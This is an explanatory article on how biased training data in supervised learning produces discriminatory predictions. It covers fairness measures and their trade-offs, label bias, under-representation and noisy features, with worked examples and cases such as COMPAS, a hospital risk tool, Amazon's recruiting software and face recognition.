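# Biased training data in supervised learning: how it produces discriminatory predictions, and what correcting it before or after training achieves and costs

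## What does a supervised learner do with its training data, and when is its output biased?

Supervised learning builds a prediction rule from past cases whose answers are already on record. A program fits a mathematical model to those cases, and the model then predicts the answers for new ones. Banks use such models to predict which borrowers will repay, employers to sort job applications, and some American courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Because the model learns from past cases, faults in those cases can pass into its predictions. If the faults affect one race or sex more than others, the predictions can put that group at a disadvantage even if nobody who built the system intended it. Most research on the problem dates from after 2016, but people in the United States actively debated what makes a test fair in the decade after the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

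### How training works

An invented company has records on 1,000 past applicants. It hired 300 of the 600 applicants in group A and 100 of the 400 in group B. Group membership is the protected attribute, meaning a characteristic, such as race or sex, where the law forbids discrimination or treats it with suspicion. For each applicant, the records contain some facts, called features, such as years of experience, degree and postcode. They also contain a recorded label, which is 1 for hired and 0 for not hired. The company wants a model that uses a new applicant's features to produce a score between 0 and 1. The company then picks a threshold and selects everyone whose score clears it.

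The model contains adjustable numbers called weights, which determine, for example, how much a year of experience adds to the score. The program starts with arbitrary weights, scores all 1,000 applicants, measures how far each score is from the recorded label, and averages the errors. It then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average, and repeats the process until the average stops falling. The loss function determines how much each error counts. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes the aim of supervised learning as predicting the outcome from the features with the lowest expected loss.

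No step in that loop checks whether a label was right. Suppose the only usable feature is the group itself, or a stand-in for it, and the loss is the squared distance between score and label. If a share q of a group has the label 1 and every member gets the same score s, the group's average loss is q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s², which is lowest when s = q. The best available scores are therefore 0.5 for everyone in A and 0.25 for everyone in B, with an average loss of 0.225 over the whole file. Giving every applicant the company-wide hiring rate of 0.4 would raise the loss to 0.24. Training therefore keeps the gap between the groups, whatever caused it. B's applicants may have had less experience, managers may have marked them down, or a clerk may have lost half the files of the B applicants whom the company hired, but the model will be the same if the resulting 1,000 rows are the same.

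Applying a threshold to the scores can make the gap between groups wider than it was in the hiring record. With a cut-off of 0.4, everyone in A passes and nobody in B does, although the company used to hire a quarter of B. Real models use many features and draw finer distinctions, but for any set of applicants with the same features, the score that minimises squared loss is still the share of them with the label 1.

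The usual checks may not catch this. Developers test a model on records held out from the same file it was trained on, so a faithfully copied fault counts as accuracy. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, also points out that a model can be highly accurate overall while systematically discriminating against particular subgroups. Ferrara's example is a profitable credit model that rejects creditworthy minority applicants because its training data encode old redlining (lenders' refusal to serve certain neighbourhoods). A group that makes up 2% of a file contributes only 2% of the average, so a model can predict poorly for that group with little effect on its overall accuracy.

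### Statistical bias and unfair treatment

"Bias" here can mean either a statistical error or unfair treatment. An estimate is statistically biased if it consistently misses its target in one direction. The score of 0.25 is an unbiased estimate of how often this company hired people from B, but it may still be part of unfair treatment if the company had been turning capable people away. Conversely, a model that overstated everyone's chances by ten percentage points would be statistically biased without changing how applicants ranked.

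Specialists in educational and psychological testing call an instrument "free from predictive bias" if its scores mean the same thing in every group. Chouldechova (2017) reports this usage in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* but warns that fairness itself is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Each measure below quantifies one thing a person might reasonably mean by "unfair", but none of them settles whether a complaint of unfairness is justified.

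### Measures that look only at decisions

The simplest measures compare selection rates, the share of each group that gets a yes. In the hiring record, these rates are 50% for A and 25% for B. Demographic parity requires them to be equal. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. For B, it is 25/50 = 0.5.

American employment regulators compare that ratio with 0.8. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, states that under guidelines from 1978, federal agencies will generally treat a group's rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). If A's rate stayed at 50%, B would need a rate of 40%, which means 160 hires instead of the 100 the company made. The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, and the guidelines include exceptions. A smaller gap can count as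 adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

The exceptions matter because the ratio does not account for group size. If each group had sent ten applicants and the company had hired five from A and three from B, the ratio would be 0.6, and one more hire from B would raise it to 0.8. Ferrara's thesis found that standard fairness metrics with fixed cut-offs often flag violations in small groups that are essentially noise, and miss real disparities in large ones. The 25-point gap in the running example is too large to be noise, at about eight times the standard error, a measure of how much such a gap varies by chance.

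The rule's official standing is now in doubt. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the commission planned to rescind the interpretive part of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and the change taking effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Rescission would not change Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the statute behind the guidelines. Workers could still sue under it over a hiring practice with a disparate impact, meaning one that disproportionately harms a group, whatever the employer intended.

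Hardt and colleagues make two objections to demographic parity as a definition of fairness. First, a company could meet it by choosing carefully among A's applicants and at random among B's, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each. They note that this can happen naturally when there is little training data on B. Second, demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups really differ in the outcome. Chouldechova thinks it suits hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but finds it hard to justify for predicting crime. A practical advantage is that anyone can compute it from the decisions and group membership alone, while the remaining measures also require knowing who deserved a yes.

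### Measures that need the true outcome

The true outcome is what the label was meant to measure, which here is the ability to do the job. Suppose for now that the company's record was right, so that 300 people in A and 100 in B could do the job. The base rate, or share of a group with the positive outcome, is then 50% in A and 25% in B.

Suppose also that a model selects 240 of A's 300 suitable applicants and 60 of its 300 unsuitable ones. The model's true positive rate in A is 80% and its false positive rate is 20%. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in B, so that suitable applicants have the same chance of being selected in either group. Equalized odds requires the same false positive rate as well.

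Calibration starts from the score instead. If 100 people in A score 0.7 and 70 of them are suitable, then 28 of the 40 people in B with that score should be suitable. If only 20 are, a score of 0.7 in B corresponds to a 50% chance of being suitable. Calibration is a very weak requirement, according to lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University. The crude model from earlier, which scores everyone in A at 0.5 and everyone in B at 0.25, is perfectly calibrated, yet a cut-off of 0.4 excludes everyone in B. A related measure is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of those marked positive who are positive. In A it is 240 out of 300, or 80%. Predictive parity means that PPV is equal across groups.

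These measures can miss bias in the data because, in practice, nobody has the true outcomes and analysts use the recorded labels instead. Measured against those labels, a model that reproduced the hiring record exactly would have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups. It would satisfy equalized odds with an impact ratio of 0.5, even if half of B's suitable applicants had been wrongly rejected. More generally, Hardt and colleagues proved that any test which uses only predictions, outcomes and group membership will fail to distinguish some situations that people might judge quite differently, because different causes can produce identical statistics.

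### Why the measures conflict

A good model may not be able to satisfy all of these at once. We can test this by keeping the threshold for A where it was and trying three thresholds for B on the same scores, with 100 suitable and 300 unsuitable people in B.

| Threshold for B | Suitable / unsuitable selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio | True positive rate | False positive rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
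| Strict | 56 / 14 | 17.5% | 0.35 | 56% | 4.7% | 80% |
| Middle | 80 / 60 | 35% | 0.70 | 80% | 20% | 57% |
| Lenient | 90 / 110 | 50% | 1.00 | 90% | 36.7% | 45% |
| *Group A, for comparison* | *240 / 60* | *50%* | | *80%* | *20%* | *80%* |

The strict threshold gives predictive parity, the middle one equalized odds, and the lenient one demographic parity. None gives two of the three.

Better engineering would not remove the conflict, short of perfection. Write p for a group's base rate, TPR for its true positive rate and FPR for its false positive rate. As shares of the group, the true positives are p × TPR and the false positives are (1 − p) × FPR. The ratio of false to true positives among those selected is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives the identity on which Chouldechova builds the argument:

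FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, as expected. If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different p, their false positive rates must differ, unless the PPV is 100% and there are no false positives.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the corresponding result for scores. Their three conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that truly positive people have the same average score, x, in both groups, and that truly negative people have the same average score, y, in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so with base rates of 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 and 0.25x + 0.75y = 0.25. The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. All three conditions can therefore hold only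 if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Meeting them even approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies to human judges as much as to software.

Much of this work was prompted by a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. For *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and followed their records for two years. The tool had wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disputed the analysis and replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Both findings are correct. In Chouldechova's analysis of the same data, 51% of Black and 39% of white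 defendants had a recorded reoffence. With those base rates, equal PPV and equal true positive rates, the identity gives a Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white one. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who did reoffend, which widened the gap further.

So the dispute was about which error matters more, and statistics could not settle it. A false positive in Broward County could deprive someone of their liberty, whereas in the hiring example it gives an unsuitable person a job. But the identity uses the recorded base rates, which may be wrong if the data are biased. The Florida figures count new charges, which depend on policing as well as conduct. If B's true base rate in the hiring example were 50% and the record wrongly put it at 25%, the measures would no longer conflict, and the record would need correcting.

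Developers can step in at three points. Pre-processing corrects the data before training, for instance by changing some of the 1,000 labels or giving some rows more weight. In-processing builds a fairness requirement into training, typically as a penalty added to the average loss. Post-processing leaves the trained model alone and changes its scores, thresholds or decisions, as with the three thresholds for B. Hardt and colleagues' version needs only a person's score and group to make each decision, but setting it up also requires outcome data.

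## What happens when the recorded labels are wrong for one group?

If managers at the invented company turned away capable people from group B, its file wrongly lists those people as unsuitable. This is called label bias, which means that recorded labels are wrong more often, or in a more harmful direction, for one group. It can arise wherever someone has to judge or notice the outcome. A hiring manager may give lower marks to CVs from one group. Police may catch a larger share of offenders in one neighbourhood than in another, so arrest records miss more of the offenders in the second. Doctors may miss an illness more often in one group, and the patients they miss are recorded as healthy.

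Developers can also choose a label that is accurate but measures the wrong thing. A hospital looking for its sickest patients might train a model on their medical bills. Even if every bill were correct, the model would miss sick people who get little care. Auditing the bills would not reveal this problem, whereas a second doctor can catch a missed diagnosis. Whether a label is wrong can also depend on what it is taken to measure, since a police file can record every arrest correctly and still be a poor record of offences.

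### When mislabelling shuts out a whole group

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) uses a simple model to show that a fairly small amount of mislabelling can have a drastic effect. The model assumes that two groups, A and B, have the same base rate and that A's labels are correct. Each group has a best rule, the most accurate one the features allow, but it still errs at random on a share h of cases because the features don't fully determine the true label. A biased labeller then records each truly positive case in B as negative with probability v.

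Suppose h = 1/3 and the best rule would accept 300 of 600 applicants from B. Of those 300, 200 are suitable and 100 are not. If managers wrongly marked 50 of the 200 as unsuitable, the recorded labels are 150 suitable and 150 unsuitable, so accepting all 300 produces as many errors on those labels as rejecting them all. If managers wrongly marked one more suitable applicant as unsuitable, rejecting all 300 produces fewer errors. The learner already rejects the other 300 applicants, most of whom really are unsuitable, so it now rejects everyone in B.

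In general, the recorded share of positives among the people whom the best rule would accept is (1 − h)(1 − v). A learner that minimises errors, and can tell the groups apart, rejects them once that share drops below one half. Rearranging gives the tipping point:

v > 1 − 1/(2(1 − h))

With h = 1/3, this is 1 − 3/4, or one positive in four.

In a variant of the model, B's positives keep their correct labels but some are missing from the file. If 100 of the 200 suitable applicants are missing, positives and negatives are again tied at 100 each, so with h = 1/3 the learner rejects all of B once more than half of its positives are gone. Reaching the tipping point takes exactly twice as many missing positives as mislabelled ones, whatever the value of h, because mislabelling a positive also adds a negative.

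| Share of cases the best rule gets wrong (h) | Learner rejects all of B if it mislabels more than | Or if the file loses more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% of B's positives | 89% of B's positives |
| 20% | 38% | 75% |
| 33% | 25% | 50% |
| 40% | 17% | 33% |
| 45% | 9% | 18% |

The harder the outcome is to predict, the less bias it takes. The two faults also add up. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give one formula for both. If an applicant from B has a true chance t of being suitable, the chance according to the biased file is

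(1 − v)t / ((1 − c)t + c)

where c is the share of B's negatives that stay in the file divided by the share of B's positives that stay. Suppose 30% of the 200 suitable applicants go missing and managers mislabel 15% of the remaining 140. That leaves 119 recorded positives against 121 recorded negatives, and the learner rejects the whole group, although neither fault would have been enough alone.

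In practice, a model would rarely reject a whole group at once like this, because people's true chances vary. When no records are missing, each B applicant's recorded chance is their true chance multiplied by 1 − v. If v is one quarter, an applicant from B needs a true chance of two-thirds to reach a recorded chance of one half. The bias therefore raises the threshold for B, but the strongest applicants still meet it. Sharma and Deshpande prove that the order of applicants within B stays the same. This helps explain another of Blum and Stangl's results, that requiring equal opportunity during training can, under certain conditions, recover the best rule from the biased data.

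This assumes that the labeller makes mistakes at random among B's positives. A manager who marks down mothers in particular, or graduates of certain colleges, would also scramble the order. The qualitative point still holds outside the model. In the experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), even a small proportion of flipped labels could affect the gap in true positive rates.

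### Predicting spending in order to find the sick

The best-known case of a wrong target comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial tool that helps choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015 and, unusually, the tool's inputs, its label and the patients' later medical records. The health system automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

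The tool did not use race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year, and its scores were well calibrated for spending. In the top 5% of predicted risk, spending averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But the scores were badly calibrated for health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients than among white patients with the same score.

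Care for Black patients in the sample cost more overall than care for white patients, because Black patients were sicker, but it cost $1,801 a year less for the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several possible reasons, including transport, jobs and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and the way doctors perceive Black patients. Whatever the reasons, an accurate prediction of spending understates how ill Black patients are, so predicting spending more accurately would not have helped.

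To estimate the effect on access, the researchers simulated swapping healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models that differed only in the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total spending, 21.0% when it was avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The chronic-conditions model's highest-risk group accounted for a smaller share of all spending than the total-spending model's (12.1% against 16.5%) but a larger share of active chronic conditions (14.8% against 10.5%).

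The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the same features and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors' discretion had made much less difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. Picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

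The replication makes it unlikely that the result was a quirk of one hospital. However, the new label may still have some of the old one's fault, because a chronic condition is counted only after a doctor diagnoses it. Black patients in the sample had fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year against 4.9) despite being sicker. If some of their illnesses went undiagnosed, even the better models understate their needs.

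### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon's abandoned recruiting software is a famous example of biased hiring data, but the public evidence about it is limited. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five unnamed people familiar with the project. They said that from 2014 the company built models to rate applicants from one to five stars, using CVs it had received over ten years, mostly from men. The models marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon neutralised those terms but could not be sure that the models would not use other terms to the same effect, and it had disbanded the team by early 2017. The tool also often recommended unqualified people. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at its recommendations.

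Dastin's report does not give the exact label the models were trained to predict, so the cause is uncertain. If the company had hired women and men at the same rate, a model trained to predict hiring would not have learned to mark down the word "women's", even with few women in the data. Either past decisions had favoured men, or the models were scoring applicants by their resemblance to earlier, mostly male applicants, which would be the wrong target.

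### Why ordinary testing misses the error

Test records held out from the same file contain the same kind of labelling errors. In the example with 600 applicants from B, suppose managers mislabelled 30% of the suitable ones. Rejecting everyone would match 65% of the recorded labels, and the best rule would match only 62%. The test would therefore favour rejecting everyone, even though that is right for only 50% of applicants and the best rule is right for 67%.

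A fairness check would show that nobody from B had been accepted, but it can mislead in other ways. In the same example, the best rule has a false positive rate of 33% in both groups. Measured on the biased file, B's rate appears to be 41%, because many of the people the rule accepts but the file records as unsuitable are actually suitable. A developer who tried to equalise the recorded rates might then make the model stricter towards B. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) warns of a "false impression of fairness" when a model meets a requirement on the noisy labels but violates it on the clean ones. The danger comes from the difference in label reliability between the groups. If the labels are equally unreliable in both, meeting equalized odds on the file guarantees equal true positive rates in reality.

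Researchers can measure the distortion in medical imaging, because some datasets have both expert labels and cheaper ones made by software. Here the label is an outline of a tumour or an organ, and the score is the overlap between the model's outline and the reference one. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, trained a model on breast scans and found it did worst on younger women. The gap between the age groups was 4.0 points of overlap when measured against the experts' outlines, but 5.6 points against the automatic ones. When they trained a model on the automatic outlines, its gap measured against the experts' outlines grew to 6.6 points. Label bias explained only part of the gap, since the model trained on expert outlines also had one, and giving each age group the same mix of easy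 and hard cases did not remove it.

Biased test labels can also make a model look fairer while it is becoming less fair. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) shrank the outlines on some of the women's pictures in a set of 30,000 face photographs. As they raised the share of shrunken outlines from 50% to 75%, the gap between men and women measured on those labels fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0.

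In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) scored the same predictions for 76 neck scans against two sets of outlines, one drawn by experts and the other by a model trained on the same kind of expert outlines. None of 63 tests for group differences was statistically significant against the experts' labels, but 11 were against the model's, all of them concerning age. Yet the age gap was smaller against the model's labels, at 0.6 points rather than 2.7. The predicting model and the labelling model agreed so closely that random variation fell by three-quarters, which made a trivial gap statistically significant. Juni and colleagues recommend that any claim about fairness state the source of the test labels and the size of a gap as well as its significance.

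### What biased labels can still establish

Accurate labels are often impossible to get. Nobody has a full list of who reoffended in Broward County, only of who was arrested. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, note that in surveys white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. For violent crime, limited evidence suggests that uneven policing matters much less. They ask how much hidden offending it would take to overturn a conclusion based on arrests.

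To keep the algebra simple, the analysis assumes that there were no false arrests and that only white defendants include "hidden recidivists", people who reoffended without being caught. Of every 1,000 white defendants in the COMPAS data, about 390 had a recorded reoffence and 610 did not. The tool flagged about 140 of the 610 as likely to reoffend, a recorded false positive rate of 23%. If 120 of the 610 had in fact reoffended, the white reoffending rate would equal the recorded Black rate, leaving 490 who did not reoffend. If the tool had flagged all 120 hidden recidivists, only 20 of the 140 flags would be mistakes, a false positive rate of 4%. If it had flagged none of them, all 140 would be mistakes, a rate of 29%. The share of white reoffenders whom the tool missed would likewise be between 37% and 60%, compared with 48% in the recorded data.

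Although these ranges are wide, even a white rate of 29% would leave a large gap, because COMPAS had wrongly flagged Black defendants at almost twice the recorded white rate of 23%. Fogliato and colleagues found that no amount of hidden offending by white defendants could equalise both error rates at that cut-off. They also found that if both groups offended at the same rate, the disparities would be larger than the recorded ones in most scenarios. Different base rates therefore don't fully explain the gap in error rates, contrary to what some of the tool's defenders had argued.

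The evidence that COMPAS is calibrated proved more fragile. In the arrest records, Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. But if 7% of white defendants had reoffended without being arrested, COMPAS would fail a standard test of calibration no matter how those defendants were distributed across the scores. It would fail another version of the test if there were just 20 such defendants at a single score level.

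Wrong labels can also make a tool look biased when it isn't. Fogliato and colleagues built a similar tool from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. That finding would disappear if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest, so an analyst who lowered white offenders' scores to correct it might be introducing a bias. A more precise estimate of the bias requires assumptions about who avoids arrest, which the arrest data cannot supply. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to more fairness measures and data problems, varying the probability that the recorded label differs from the true outcome.

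### Searching for the wrong labels

The 2026 study of face photographs by Parikh and colleagues adapts a method called confident learning to find biased labels directly. A program divides the data into five parts, trains on four and predicts the fifth, so that it never checks a label it was trained on. It then flags every pixel where a confident prediction contradicts the recorded outline, and compares the suspected error rates of the groups. With undamaged labels, the rate for women was 3.1%. It rose to 9.3% when a quarter of their outlines were wrong and to 15.0% when half were, while the rate for men stayed at about 3%. The method also correctly indicated that the women's outlines were too small.

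When all of the women's outlines were wrong, the signal weakened, because the model had learned the error and its predictions no longer differed from the wrong outlines. A difference between prediction and label also can't show, by itself, whether the label is wrong or the case is difficult. On photographs of skin lesions, the suspected error rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before the researchers had altered anything. The annotators may have been less careful with darker skin, or the lesions may have been harder to outline.

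*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) tests a way to find wrong labels from a model's mistakes. An influence function estimates, without retraining the model, how the error on a test case would change if one training example counted slightly more. Examples that would make the mistakes worse get higher scores and are treated as possibly mislabelled. In a set of handwritten fours and nines, the researchers relabelled 20% of the nines as fours, and the method caught almost 90% of the false labels while flagging only 0.4% of the correct ones. They then simulated missed diagnoses in a set of chest X-rays by changing 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs to negative. The false labels still tended to score higher, but many correct ones also scored high, so a hospital using the method would have to recheck many sound diagnoses. The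 method also relies on test labels to identify the model's mistakes, and the researchers altered only the training labels. If the test labels shared the bias, some correct predictions would be counted as errors and some errors would be missed.

A small sample of independently checked labels is therefore valuable even when relabelling the whole file would cost too much. It is also the only one of these approaches that could have exposed the hospital tool's fault, because the spending figures used as its labels were accurate. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the tool's scores with diagnoses and laboratory results.

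## What happens when a group is missing from the data or poorly recorded in it?

Even if every label in a dataset is correct, a model trained on it can predict badly for one group. The dataset may contain too few records from the group, or the group may follow a different pattern from everyone else. The facts recorded about its members may be less informative. The dataset may also include outcomes only for people approved in the past.

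### Too few records, or a different pattern

Suppose the invented company now uses its records of past recruits to predict whether applicants would do the job well. It has records for 900 recruits from group A and 25 from group B. In both groups, half of all applicants would do well, and the company hires anyone whose predicted chance is at least 40%. If the model estimates one rate for each group, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points for A and 10 for B. The estimate for A will almost certainly be above the cut-off. But there is an 11% chance that nine or fewer of the 25 recruits from B did well, in which case the estimate for B would fall below the cut-off and the company would reject every applicant from that group.

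Chance makes B's estimate too high as often as too low, whereas in Blum and Stangl's model the missing records all belonged to suitable people, so the estimate is too low. More records would reduce the chance error, and with 400 recruits from B, the standard error would fall to 2.5 points.

Collecting more data or reweighting the groups would not help if the same fact meant different things in the two groups. Suppose 200 of A's recruits had a career break, usually because they had been dismissed, and 60 of them (30%) did well. In a larger sample from B, 50 recruits had a break, usually to look after children, and 35 of them (70%) did well. A model that ignores group membership would combine them, estimate a 38% chance of success (95 of 250), and reject everyone with a career break. Ten times as much data in the same proportions would only make the 38% estimate more precise. Giving the two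 groups equal weight would raise it to 50%, which is too high for A and too low for B. The company needs a model that can treat the two kinds of break differently, or a feature that records the reason for the break.

### Thin credit files

Features can also be less informative for one group. Suppose half of the applicants in each of two groups, A and B, would repay a loan, and credit files correctly classify 90% of people in A as good or bad risks but only 70% in B. A good file then means a 90% chance of repayment in A but only 70% in B. A lender that requires an 80% chance and knows how reliable the files are will approve half of A and nobody in B, although the groups are equally creditworthy. If the lender required only 20%, the less accurate files would help B, because applicants with bad files would have a 30% chance of repayment and be approved, while those in A would have a 10% chance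 and be rejected.

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found this kind of gap in American mortgage lending. They linked credit reports for 50 million people to property records and marketing data, and inferred minority status from names and addresses. They measured a credit score's accuracy by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen person who repays above a randomly chosen person who defaults. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC of a widely used score was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

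Differences in what the files contained explained 46% to 53% of the accuracy gaps. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious past default, which made later defaults harder to predict. The rest of the gaps was concentrated among people who had never defaulted, and may partly reflect less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to predict.

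Blattner and Nelson also tested whether better modelling would close the gap, training their own models on about 365,000 mortgage applicants with up to 219 features. The gap barely changed when they trained a separate model for each group or reweighted the data so that the groups counted equally. It was therefore not mainly caused by a shortage of minority applicants in the training data or by a model fitted to the majority's pattern.

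In an economic model of how mortgage lenders decide, the gap in approval rates between minority and non-minority applicants would shrink by up to half if credit scores were equally precise for both groups. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders had been rejecting even though the loans made economic sense. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, including that lenders know how precise each group's scores are.

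A noisy feature can cause a gap in prediction error between two groups even when it is equally noisy for both. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) explains that the noise flattens the line a model fits, which pulls predictions towards the overall average. This does the most harm to a group whose members are far from that average, which tends to lie closer to the larger group.

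### Splitting the gap into bias, variance and noise

A developer who finds a higher error rate in one group needs to know which of these problems is responsible. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, adapt a standard decomposition of prediction error for this purpose. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a new sample of the same size. A group's average error then has three parts, and the gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in each part:

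error gap = |difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance|

| Part | What it measures | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | How much predictions change from one training sample to another | More records, especially from the group with the noisier estimates |
| Bias | How far the typical prediction is from the best one that the features allow | A more flexible model |
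| Noise | The errors that even the best possible model would make with these features | New or more accurate features |

"Bias" here has the narrow statistical meaning of error that comes from the choice of model. In the examples above, the 25 recruits are a problem of variance, the career breaks one of bias, and the thin credit files one of noise. Differences between groups in bias, variance and noise can also cancel out, so two groups may have similar error rates for different reasons. For yes-or-no predictions, the formula needs extra weights, because a random change can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

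Chen and colleagues prove that if the noise differs between groups, a model can equalise their error rates only by using new information or by making predictions worse than the best available. They therefore recommend looking for better data before imposing a fairness requirement.

To estimate how much more data would help, they train models on larger and larger samples and fit a curve to each group's error:

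error = αn^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of training records, and α, β and δ are numbers fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as n grows, while δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. If the groups have different values of δ, collecting more records of the same kind will not eliminate the gap in error between them.

Chen and colleagues used a census file of 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap between men's and women's false negative rates (the share of high earners whom the model missed) by 40%. But they estimated from the trend that even unlimited data would leave gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates. The gap in false negative rates was largest among executives and managers, where the model missed 41% of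 high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that more detailed job categories might help. They also predicted book ratings from the text of reviews, and estimated that collecting more reviews of books by women could eliminate the gap in prediction error between male and female authors.

In a model that predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients, a group's share of the data was a poor guide to its error rate. White patients made up 71% of the data, but Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4%, had the lowest error rate.

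Developers using this method can estimate variance by retraining on random subsets of the data, but they need further assumptions to separate noise from bias, because nobody knows what the best possible model would predict. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) makes the same point. The method also assumes the recorded labels are correct, so it would not have uncovered the fault in the hospital tool that predicted spending.

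### Chest X-rays and faces

The most direct way to test under-representation is to change the mix of the training set and keep the task the same. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal and colleagues (2020) did this with two large public collections of chest X-rays. They varied the proportion of women in the training set from none to all and tested the models on both sexes. Accuracy fell for whichever sex was under-represented. Even when that sex made up a quarter of the training set, the models' average performance on it was significantly worse than with an even split. The mix can therefore matter, though other experiments suggest that under-representation often does less harm than researchers had assumed.

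Face analysis made the issue widely known. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs were wrong about up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Two existing collections of test photographs were about 80% and 86% lighter-skinned, so a company that relied on them could easily have overlooked the problem. The companies' training data were not public, so the study could not establish the cause. It also did not test how well programs identify individuals, which is what police and border agencies use the technology for.

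The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tests face recognition software. In 2019, it reported that most of the algorithms it had examined performed differently across demographic groups. Accuracy has improved greatly since then, but groups still differ widely in their rates of false matches, where the software treats two different people as the same person.

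NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives examples from a test in which algorithms searched a database for people who were not in it. The rate of false alarms was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women in one example, and about 19 times higher for West African women in another. Results varied widely between products, and with one algorithm, every group's rate was within three times that of Eastern European women.

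Part of these gaps comes from the make-up of the database. Most false matches are between people of the same sex and region, and the database held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women. East Asian women therefore had roughly 3.4 times as many chances of a false match, but that is far too small a difference to explain a 200-fold gap. The database held only 10,675 West African women, which should have lowered their rate.

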